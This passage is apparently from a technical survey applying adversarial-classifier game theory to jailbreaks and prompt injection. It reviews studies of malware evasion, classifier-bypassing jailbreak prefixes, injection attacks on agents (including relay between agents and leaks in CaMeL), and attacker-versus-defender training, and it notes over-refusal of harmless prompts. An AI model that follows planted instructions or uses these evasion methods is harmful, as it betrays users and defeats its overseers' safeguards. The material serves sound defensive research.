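Whether that is reassuring depends on how many words a spammer can add or change and how much he knows about the classifier. The spammer in the 2004 game could add or change about 20 words per email, well short of 50, but nobody had measured that limit. A spammer who had to learn the classifier's weights by sending test emails would need more changes to do the same damage, so his curve would fall more slowly.

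Sometimes an attack has only a few levels of strength. Biggio and colleagues also studied a system that checks both a person's face and fingerprint. At the setting they chose, it accepted 90% of genuine users and one impostor in a thousand. An impostor with a perfect copy of the user's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. Designers had commonly assumed that an impostor would have to fake both. The researchers simulated each copy by giving the impostor a genuine user's matching score, so an actual rubber fingerprint would probably do worse.

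### When two curves cross

In the spam example, one filter was best throughout. Often the curves cross, and then there is no best classifier without a stated budget. Suppose two filters each block 1% of legitimate email, and an evaluator works out the best attack on each. Filter A relies on a few words with large weights, and filter B spreads its weights over many words. Out of 100 spam emails, they catch:

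| Words the spammer may change | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 90 |
| 1 | 90 | 85 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 70 |
| 4 | 5 | 55 |

Filter A is better against spammers who change at most one word, and filter B is better against everyone else. Suppose some spammers change nothing and the rest change three words. Filter A catches 8 more emails per hundred than B from the first group and 50 fewer from the second, so the defender should choose B if the second group sends more than 8/58, or about 14%, of the spam. She couldn't work this out from a report that gave only "filter A catches 98%" or "filter B catches 70% under attack."

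The comparison also fails if the evaluator reuses one attack. Suppose he finds the three best words to add against filter A and sends the same altered emails to filter B. If B gives those words almost no weight, it still catches about 90 of the emails, and he wrongly concludes that B is nearly immune to three-word attacks. B would catch only 70 if he chose the three words to defeat it. He has to design the attack again for each classifier and search equally hard each time, because a classifier also looks robust when the search stops too early.

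Biggio and colleagues found a real example of crossing curves in a network intrusion detector, though here the attacker tampered with the training data. One setting performed slightly better than the other with no attack, but worse once about 1% of the training data came from the attacker. The other setting's performance barely dropped until the attacker's share passed 30%.

Defenders can also prepare for stronger attacks than they face. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) trained classifiers against attackers of various assumed strengths and found that those built for severe attacks can be overly pessimistic when the actual attacks are mild. The accuracy of such a classifier starts low under mild attacks and stays flat as attacks get stronger.

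### Attacks that have to leave a working file

All these attackers change numbers in a list of features. A malware author has to change a program and keep it working. Adding an object to a PDF file, for example, also makes the file larger, so two features change together. Distance in feature space is a poor guide to what he can do, because he can insert a lot of useless code without harming the attack, but removing a single tag may stop the malicious script from running.

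*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a defence against the mathematical attacker protects against a real one. It uses detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013, with 6,087 yes/no features, and its successor Hidost, with 961, look at a file's structure by recording which chains of references it contains. PDFRate looks at content and metadata, such as file size and how often certain keywords appear. The paper tests two versions of PDFRate, one with 135 numerical features and one that records only whether each of those features is zero.

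The real attack was EvadeML, a program that evolves malicious files. It randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a PDF, runs each variant in a sandbox to check that it is still malicious, and gets the detector's score. It then uses the most promising variants to produce the next generation, for up to 20 generations of 48 files each. Tong and colleagues measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML found no variant that stayed malicious and evaded the detector.

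They hardened each detector by repeated retraining: attack the current version, add the successful evasions to the training data, train again, and stop when no new evasions appear. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, proved that when this process finishes, it minimises an upper bound on the classifier's loss under attack. The proof concerns whichever attack the defender used in the retraining. Tong and colleagues used the mathematical attack for one set of detectors and EvadeML itself for another:

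| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened on mathematical attack | Same, with conserved features | Hardened on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes/no | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

For the two structural detectors, the mathematical attack was a poor substitute for EvadeML. Hardening against it helped a great deal, but EvadeML still got 38 of the 100 files past SL2013 and 30 past Hidost. For the numerical version of PDFRate, the mathematical attack was a good substitute. The yes/no version needed no hardening at all, which surprised the researchers. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the mathematics of the attack, which was much the same in every case.

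Conserved features are those that an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malicious function, such as the reference that makes a script run when someone opens the file. Tong and colleagues used an automatic procedure to find 8 of them in SL2013, 7 in Hidost and 4 in the yes/no version of PDFRate. They then repeated the mathematical attack but barred the attacker from changing these features, which raised robustness from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. A likely reason is that the unrestricted attacker had been deleting features that real malware needs, so retraining reduced the weight the detector gave them.

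Ordinary statistical methods don't reliably find conserved features. When a standard method picked the 8 most useful features for SL2013, only 3 were conserved. A malicious script needs some conserved features, such as a file's list of pages, in order to run, but harmless files may have them too, so they can be weak evidence of malice. The best statistical clues are often things like the absence of an author's name, which a malware writer leaves out through laziness and can easily add.

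A detector that used only the 8 conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it was impractical because it missed 11% of ordinary malware even when set to flag 4% of harmless files. Some of the hardened detectors had a milder version of this problem. After hardening on the mathematical attack, the numerical version of PDFRate had perfect robustness, but it caught noticeably less ordinary malware when its false positive rate was set below 1.5%. Hidost also did so when the rate was below 1%. Most companies would want to operate in that range, because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Conserved features also reduced this loss in detection.

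### One real attack is not enough

The last column of the table looks like the best defence, but those detectors had trained on the same attack that tested them, much as the aware filter of 2004 faced exactly the spammer it expected. Tong and colleagues went on to try other attacks. MalGAN uses a neural network to decide which features to add to a malicious file. It reduced the robustness of most detectors hardened on EvadeML to 0%, while all three detectors hardened with conserved features stayed at 100%. (MalGAN alters feature lists instead of producing files, but because it only adds features, the researchers judged that an attacker could build the files.)

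They also wrote their own attack, which exploited a bug in how PDFRate reads a file and hid the conserved features from the detector. A classifier that used only those features fell to 0%, but the one that had held them fixed during hardening stayed at 98% because it had also learned to use many others.

The repair had limits. Another attack puts malicious code into a harmless file instead of disguising a malicious one. It got a substantial number of files past the structural detectors by placing scripts in parts of the file that neither detector examines. Retraining can't help a detector catch a change that its features don't record, and the researchers suggest that detectors of this type may be inherently hard to harden.

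An evaluator should compare the modelled attacker with at least one real attacker, and preferably several who use different methods, before relying on the model. If the evaluator has only one real attack, it is more useful for testing a defence than for training one.

### Swapping one feature for another

The costs in a mathematical attack can also be wrong in the other direction, making evasion look harder than it is. If a spammer replaces "money" with "cash", a cost function based on the number of changed words counts two changes, one removal and one addition. The swap barely hurts the spammer, since the email still sells the same product. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, therefore put interchangeable words, including misspellings, into groups. In their model, swapping words within a group has no cost, but removing a word without replacing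 it does. In simulated attacks on filters trained on the Enron emails, allowing these swaps greatly reduced the cost of evasion, and larger groups reduced it further.

Substitution is a particular problem for filters that use few features. Designers often drop the less informative words to avoid overfitting. Suppose "money" is common in spam and "cash" is rare, so the designer keeps only "money". A spammer can then switch to "cash", which the filter ignores. A filter that used both words might still catch the message.

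Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on the Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. The number of words that gave the lowest error tended to be higher under attack than without one. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) also report that selecting features can make a classifier easier to evade. The most robust of Biggio and colleagues' eight spam filters was one that used 20,000 words. Hidost, with 961 features, was easier to evade than SL2013, with 6,087, even though Hidost's designers had reduced the number of features partly to make evasion harder.

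One remedy is to use a single feature for each group of interchangeable words, such as "money" and "cash". This method often did better than Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg models on the Enron emails, but it did relatively badly on Ling-Spam. Hidost also merges features with similar meanings, and it stopped only 2% of attacks before hardening, so merging alone is not a dependable defence.

Li and Vorobeychik's other remedy is a Stackelberg game with many attackers. Each spam email in the training data represents one attacker and shows what he would send without a filter. To keep the calculation manageable, they group these emails into 100 clusters and use one attacker for each. They choose the filter's weights, compute how each attacker would respond, add those responses to the list of possible attacks, and repeat until no new attacks appear. The resulting filters had the lowest error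 in every comparison and used more features as the attackers became stronger.

However, the attackers in the main comparisons were weak. They used the cost functions that the defence had assumed, and they could make only 5 or 10 queries to the filter before choosing an email, whereas those in Lowd and Meek's experiments typically made thousands. A spammer who made more queries, or used substitutes that the researchers had not put in the groups, might do considerably better.

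## Testing the game's assumptions on jailbreaks and prompt injection

To model word swaps in spam, Li and Vorobeychik had to list in advance which words a spammer could exchange for which. Nobody could write such a list for a language model, because a user can put the same request in another language, in a cipher, as a story or across several messages. The classical games make five other assumptions that are also easier to accept for spam than for prompts. This table compares all six with the two main attacks on language models:

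| Classical assumption | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known set of changes with a measurable cost | Any wording; the main cost is a less useful answer | Any text in the space he controls; disguise costs little | Weighing gain against cost, but no fixed budget of changes |
| Payoffs both sides know | Attackers want very different things | The user bears the loss and the provider chooses the defence | Worst-case guarantees, if the defender knows the losses |
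| An attacker who finds his best response | He has to search, with no guarantee | The same, often with less feedback | Measured robustness as an upper limit |
| Convex, bounded action spaces and a unique equilibrium | No | No | Some equilibrium exists, but nobody can compute it |
| A fixed order of moves | The provider leads, then patches | The provider leads, but the attacker writes before he knows the user's request | Stackelberg as a first approximation |
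| One attempt per attack | He retries until something stops him | One planted text reaches many agents | Success rates for a stated number of attempts |

### What a disguise costs

Rewording a prompt takes seconds, so the main cost of a disguise is that it may spoil the answer. A model may decode a request in a cipher, fail to refuse it, and then get the answer wrong because it was also working on the cipher. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this loss as

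tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy,

where the accuracy under the jailbreak counts only questions that the model did not refuse.

It is hard to grade answers to dangerous questions, so the researchers made models refuse harmless ones. They instructed or trained some models to decline questions on biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, without changing the numbers, so that its safety training made it refuse. They also wrote a parallel set of problems about unicorns and potions to check that odd wording alone was not causing the errors.

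The tax varied greatly between attacks. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant had almost no tax. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school maths from 94% to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Attacks that succeeded more often did not consistently have a higher or lower tax.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using biology and general science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had not found that larger Llama models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which stronger models are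 better at decoding, but even a strong model cannot recover information that an attack loses when it rewrites the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

These averages overstate how much capability an attacker has to give up. In the spam game, the spammer looks for the disguise that works with the least sacrifice, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The most successful one, an automated search for a prefix that confuses the classifiers, got 92% to 100% of harmful test requests through on the three models they protect. It reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by about 2%. Prefixes that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did no more damage to the answers, whereas in Brückner and Scheffer's game the penalty rises with the distance moved. Zhu and colleagues conclude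 that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

The tax may still matter for longer tasks. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on recall questions (21.8% against 12.0%). In a preliminary test on a many-step task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average. All of this depends on harmless questions being a fair substitute for harmful ones.

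The 2004 game also assumes that a spammer incurs a cost for each email he alters. With jailbreaks, a single run of the automated search produced 135 prefixes, and an attacker can put any of them in front of new questions. The search takes effort once and each reuse takes very little, so a defence that makes the search harder deters someone with one question more than someone with a thousand.

Rewording a prompt injection hardly reduces its value to the attacker. If he wants an agent to send him money, the payment is worth the same to him however he words the injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes one restriction, that he leaves the rest of the hotel review or bank record unchanged to avoid suspicion.

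Attackers who use jailbreaks or prompt injection still weigh gain against cost, as the spammer did in the 2004 game. But the spammer's budget covered only a limited number of words per email, and no comparable spending limit stops someone from rewording a prompt.

### Who gains and who loses

Spammers mostly want sales, while people who attempt jailbreaks may be curious, want to cause serious harm, or want a reward for reporting the flaw. Many of the jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' collection came from outside testers who wanted such a reward. A provider who sees an attempt can't tell what success would be worth to the person making it. She also doesn't know her own payoff well, since much of the harm would fall on people who are not her customers.

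For a language model, refusing a harmless request is a false positive. A nurse has good reason to ask about lethal doses, and a model that refuses to answer her has failed at its job. She can see the refusal and rephrase, whereas the recipient of an email may never learn that a filter deleted it. An attacker also sees the refusal and learns something about which requests the model refuses.

Modelling prompt injection as a game requires a third player, because the provider chooses the defence and the attacker plants the text, but the user loses the money or data. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 to the user, and a filter lowers the share of tasks completed from 70% to 50% because it deletes harmless text the agent needed. One task in fifty involves planted text, and the filter cuts the attacker's success rate from 30% to 5%. The user is better off with the filter if the harm from a successful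 injection exceeds 0.2/(0.02 × 0.25), or 40. If the provider values the lost tasks as much as the user does but bears only a tenth of the harm from injections, the provider prefers the filter only when the harm to the user exceeds 400. When the harm is between 40 and 400, the provider leaves out a filter that the user would want.

The loss of completed tasks in this example is realistic. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on two related benchmarks. One of these, AgentDojo, is a set of simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. Two of the filters reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

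Without knowing the attacker's payoffs, the provider can't calculate a Nash equilibrium. She can still use a minimax strategy to limit her worst-case loss, but this doesn't guarantee a limit on the user's losses if she counts only her own.

### Searching for a best response

In Brückner and Scheffer's game, a formula gives the attacker's best response, but an attacker writing a prompt has to search for one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that this search is hard because the space of texts is vast and discrete, and a small change in wording can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. Gradient-based attacks treat words as points in a continuous space, move those points, and then have to convert the result back into words. One well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces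 of words). Lowd and Meek's attacker needed about as many with a full dictionary, but they could prove that his result was close to optimal for linear filters, whereas no such proof exists for attacks on prompts.

People are often better than programs at finding jailbreaks, and skilled people still find some that automated methods miss. With image classifiers, by contrast, an algorithm that needs little compute finds errors far more reliably than any person could.

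A test by Ma and colleagues shows how far a search for attacks can fall short of the attacker's best response. Their program rewrites an injection over six rounds, using only the number of times each version succeeded. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, on the messaging tasks, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded in 86.7% of cases and the optimised one in 50.5%. A true best response could never do worse than the fixed attack, because the attacker could use that one. Ma and colleagues ruled this out by requiring every injection to differ from the ones the program started with. An evaluator should report whichever attack did best and treat its success rate as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

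The conditions for a unique equilibrium also fail. They require convex action spaces, in which any point between two possible actions is also possible, and there is no prompt halfway between two prompts. An equilibrium still exists if prompts have a maximum length and computers store the model's weights with limited precision, because both players then have a finite number of actions and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. But computing it is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

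Having several equilibria wouldn't matter in a zero-sum game, because they all give the same payoffs and the players lose nothing by choosing strategies from different ones. A provider who cares about harmless requests can't rely on this, because her game isn't zero-sum.

### Who moves first, and how often

A provider releases a model, and people then probe it for as long as they like. This is closer to a Stackelberg game than to a Nash game, in which neither side sees the other's choice. The Stackelberg game fits very well when anyone can download the model's weights, because the attacker can study every weight and the provider can't take the copies back.

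An attacker who uses a model through a website usually sees only its replies, and the provider can change the model overnight. Brückner and colleagues suggest that a series of simultaneous games describes the situation better than a single Stackelberg game when the learner can add each new attack to her training data and update. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats the defender as the leader within a single conversation. In each round she commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing his next prompt. If she steers him towards a safer topic instead of refusing, she avoids an immediate failure but gives him another round.

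An attacker who plants a prompt injection sees less than a jailbreaker does. Ma and colleagues assume that he knows neither the defence nor what the user will ask for when he leaves his text on a web page. The provider has already committed to a defence, but the attacker doesn't see it, so for any one user the game resembles a simultaneous one. He becomes more like a Stackelberg follower as he counts his successes and rewrites the text.

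Both kinds of attacker can try again, but someone attempting jailbreaks may lose his account. Someone who writes a prompt injection may have no account to lose, and he doesn't need to repeat the attack himself. If a thousand agents read his page and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, he can expect ten successes. He never learns about the failures, and they have no consequences for him.

### A game of combined skills

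*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models jailbreaking without the prompts, which makes the game simple enough to solve. An attack is an intent, meaning what the attacker wants, combined with k skills for hiding it, such as role-play or metaphor. The defender divides a total effort of c among all pairs of an intent and a combination of skills. If she assigns effort r to a pair, she stops that attack with probability r. The attacker knows which combination is least defended for his intent and uses it.

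Because he always picks the weakest, effort on any other combination is wasted unless she defends them all equally. If there are N combinations and she devotes everything to one intent, she stops it with probability c/N. She does best to choose the most common intent, which has probability p, and the attacker's overall success rate is then

1 − (c/N) × p.

Suppose there are ten skills, c is 5, and 30% of attackers share the most common intent. With one skill per attack, N is 10 and the success rate is 85%. With two, there are 45 combinations and the success rate is about 97%. With three, there are 120 combinations and the rate is about 99%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a defender can't keep up by spending more, because the number of combinations grows too fast.

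The formula assumes that effort never carries over from one combination to another, so a model that has learned to refuse a request in a role-play would be no better at refusing it in a metaphor. If effort carried over perfectly, one unit would stop an intent in every disguise, and five units would fully cover the five most common intents however many skills there were. Real safety training falls between these extremes, and the size of the attacker's advantage depends almost entirely on how much effort carries over. Wu and colleagues also prove that when carry-over is limited, each further unit of effort helps the defender no more than the one before.

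Their basic game gives the attacker full value for any answer he obtains. In an extended version, usefulness falls towards zero as he adds skills, so some finite number of skills must be best for him. The jailbreak tax affects what that number is. Take the same ten skills, let the defender put all five units into the attacker's intent and the number of skills he uses, and let each skill reduce the value of the answer by a fixed percentage:

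| Skills combined | Chance of getting through | Expected value, 20% lost per skill | Expected value, 5% lost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

He combines two skills at 20% and three at 5%, where he gains considerably more. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the figure for strong models is closer to 5% than to 20%.

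Wu and colleagues also built a practical attacker that probes a model with each skill and then concentrates on its weak points. Against GPT-3.5 with a filter, 20% of attempts produced a helpful answer when the attacker had two skills to choose from, 31% when it had five, and 45% when it had ten. Combining two skills at a time raised this to 50%. These results agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence for this particular game, because an attacker that tries more options and keeps the best would improve against almost any defence.

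They propose deceiving the attacker. The defender pretends to be weak against one combination and answers it with something harmless and uninformative. If the attacker believes her, he concentrates on that combination, and she no longer has to spread her effort over all of them. They prove that this deception is the best possible defence in their game. It works only if the attacker cannot recognise a bad answer, which is plausible for someone asking about unfamiliar chemistry. It would not work on someone who can run the code he asked for, or on someone who uses a prompt injection to steal money and knows whether it has arrived.

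The game also has no term for harmless requests. Wu and colleagues mention the trade-off between safety and usefulness only as one reason the defender's effort is limited, so their solution doesn't determine how many harmless requests the defender should be willing to refuse.

### Restricting what an agent may do

An attacker who plants an injection expects to gain p × G − W, where p is the chance that the agent obeys, G is what the attacker gets if it does, and W is the cost of writing the text. A defender can lower p with a filter, or lower G by limiting what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text. A filter that lets through 1% of attempts will eventually fail against an attacker who keeps trying, but if the agent has no means of sending money, a thief who wants a transfer gains nothing even when an injection succeeds.

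Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Before reading the calendar, the assistant fixes a plan to read it and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient. It can still change what the email says, so the fixed plan prevents an attacker from stealing the schedule but not from sending the boss a false one.

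CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes this further. It works in three steps:

1. A privileged language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. It can't take any actions.
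3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each action. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone not entitled to see it.

Neither of CaMeL's two models has to recognise an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the system adds a policy layer around the model instead of modifying it, so a company can use CaMeL without access to the model's weights.

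The attacker can still do harm without changing the program. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the program already contains a payment, and the attacker may be able to redirect it by changing the account number on the bill. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that planted false data instead of instructions. A widely used filter detected none of them. CaMeL with its normal policies let 23.1% succeed. A strict version, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the path the program takes, let none succeed. However, the paper notes that writing complete policies is much harder outside a benchmark.

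Agents that pass work to one another create another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one agent had access to a database, a second could send messages, and a third directed them. CaMeL protected each one separately. An instruction hidden in the database passed harmlessly through the first agent and the director, which both treated it as data. The director then included it in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to zero when the agents had to send instructions and data separately. An attacker who knew about this gap would aim for it, and so could succeed more often than the 0.2% suggests.

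Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. One was in a loop that reruns a blocked program. Each run can reveal one bit of a secret, so enough runs can reveal all of it. They built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that untrusted data can't influence trusted results unless the programmer explicitly allows it. The proof excludes what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. It covers every possible input, including the attacker's best response, so no one has to find that response. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on banking tasks.

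These restrictions make the system less useful, and the loss can be excessive. On the messaging tasks in Ma and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 95.2% without a defence and 23.8% with CaMeL, although the best attack on the undefended model had succeeded only 3.8% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell slightly further, from 95.2% to 19.0%, but attacks on it had succeeded 42.9% of the time, so there were more for the defence to prevent. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks completed. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the loss was smaller for stronger models, probably because they write better programs.

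### Whether there is a game to solve

Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. They also describe a loop that most adaptive attacks share, in which a person or program proposes some inputs, scores them, keeps the best and adjusts. They judge a defence by the strongest attacker who knows how it works and has ample computing power, and they used such attackers to break 12 published defences. This standard requires only a goal that the evaluator can check, so it applies even without an equilibrium, known payoffs or convexity.

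The opposing view starts from the observation in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) that equilibrium concepts typically rely on optimising over well-defined, symbolic sets of strategies, which open-ended language does not provide. That paper and *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) therefore redefine the moves so that each player chooses a prompt that guides a language model's reasoning. An equilibrium is then a pair of prompts and resulting behaviour that are consistent with each other. This definition is coherent, but the equilibrium depends on the particular language models used and could change if one were replaced.

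The correct label can also be unclear, which is a deeper difficulty. Every email in the 2004 game was either spam or legitimate. But if a user tells an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, he wants it to follow the instructions on that list, except any that someone else added. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on such open-ended tasks. They tested optimised injections against GPT-4o mini with a filter that had stopped every fixed attack. The injections succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user had let outside text determine the action, and in 17.3% where he had specified everything. There were only 24 cases of the first kind, but the same pattern appeared with other filters.

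For an evaluator, Nasr and colleagues have the better argument. Without solving any game, an evaluator can measure how often a determined attacker reaches a stated goal. The sceptics are right that she can't calculate what that attacker will do, so neither an equilibrium score like Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' nor a filter like the 2004 one, which works backwards from the optimal disguise, carries over to open-ended text. Restricting an agent restores some of the earlier certainty. When a program has two steps and a fixed recipient, the defender can list everything an injection could still change and decide how much harm each change would do.

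## Training language models by playing attacker against defender

Nobody can compute the equilibrium of a game whose moves are prompts, but developers can have two models play it. One writes attacks, the other answers them, and both learn from the results. Developers hope the defender ends up close to an equilibrium strategy and so resists attackers it didn't face in training. This training has made defenders more robust so far, but the gains depend heavily on how closely later attacks resemble those the training attacker could write.

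In the 2004 spam game, each side worked out a full best response before the other moved. Here both sides improve in small steps. A typical round goes like this:

1. The attacker model receives a seed request and rewrites it. It disguises a harmful seed, and it makes a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The defender model answers the rewritten request without seeing the seed.
3. A third model, the judge, rates the answer.
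4. Reinforcement learning adjusts both players, so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely.

The harmless seeds matter because without them the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

### Zero-sum self-play

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Apart from small bonuses for following the rules, the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

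The argument assumes only that a plain refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below 0. If some prompt produced a harmful answer, the attacker could push the average below 0 by sending that prompt every time. The attacker would gain by switching, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium.

"Safely" here means safely in the judge's opinion. Liu and colleagues say an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and their tests suggest training stopped well short of one. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps revising the prompt, fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

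Self-play worked better than training on a fixed list of attacks. On a larger Qwen model, jailbreaks from the public WildJailbreak collection succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after the defender trained on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. The attacks also stayed more varied. An attacker that trained against an unchanging defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks in self-play.

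Self-play alone made the larger model worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4o on a chat benchmark fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in ordinary training examples brought the win rate back to 38.1%, but gave up some of the safety gain. (The 37.2% above is for this mixed version. Without the extra examples, the figure was 27.2%.)

### Why AdvGame drops the zero-sum reward

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. Suppose the defender gets 1 for answering a harmless request helpfully and 0 for anything else. A zero-sum attacker then does as well by making the defender produce gibberish as by making it refuse. If gibberish is easier to cause, the attacker will learn to cause it, and the defender will get little practice at telling harmful requests from harmless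 ones.

The AdvGame system gives the attacker the opposite goal from the defender, rather than the negative of the defender's score. If the seed is harmful, the defender should deflect by offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker's goal is to make it comply. If the seed is harmless, the defender should comply, and the attacker's goal is to make it deflect. Gibberish now earns neither of them a reward, so the game is not zero-sum.

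AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles, because a model that writes harmful attacks on request is unsafe. Its judge compares two answers and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each answer. The training examples come from a running average of each model's recent versions, which keeps training from changing abruptly after every update.

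They then attacked the trained models afresh, using requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores a branching tree of prompts. GCG uses gradients to find a suffix, which is usually unreadable. AdvGame's own attacker got ten tries at each request. The table gives attack success rates:

| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
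| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, but the two perform about equally against GCG, which produces unreadable ones, and Self-RedTeam is slightly better on Qwen. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left unreadable attacks out of training and suggest catching them with a separate filter for improbable text. Anyone who uses the Qwen model without such a filter can expect at least a quarter of these attacks to succeed.

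It could well be more than a quarter. PAIR, TAP and GCG searched for new prompts against each model, but they ran with default settings and nobody adapted them to AdvGame. Nasr and colleagues object to this practice in general. The rates also vary with the tester. When Paulus and colleagues tested the Qwen model that Self-RedTeam's developers had released, PAIR succeeded 37.2% of the time, about twice the 18.5% in the developers' own test.

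Much of AdvGame's gain did not require an attacker that learns to attack better. On WildJailbreak's fixed prompts, the attack success rate against Qwen was 69.6% before training and 8.5% after. When the attacker learned only to write in the right format, the rate after training was 16.6%. Scoring answers one at a time instead of comparing them raised the rate to 30.8%, and dropping the running average raised it to 49.5%, so both choices mattered more than training the attacker. But fixed prompts may understate how much a defender gains from practising against an attacker that adapts.

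The main drawback of the training was that both models refused more harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. On such prompts from WildJailbreak, Qwen's compliance fell from 100% to 94.4%, and Llama's from 98.8% to 69.9%. Llama's compliance rose slightly on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so its mistaken refusals seem to come more from disguised wording than from alarming subjects. Qwen's score on a general knowledge test stayed at 71.8%, and both models improved by six or seven points on one of two chat benchmarks.

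### Prompt injection as a game of many steps

An agent that books a trip or buys a product reads many pieces of outside text, and an attacker may control several of them. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) models this as a Markov game, in which each move changes the situation that both players face next. If the agent ignores the first text the attacker plants, the attacker sees what the agent did instead and revises the next one. The agent might finish the purchase correctly and still leak a passcode while doing so.

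Software checks at the end whether the task was completed and whether the attack succeeded. The attacker gets 1 for a success and 0.05 for a properly formatted failure. The defender's payoffs are:

| Outcome | Defender's payoff |
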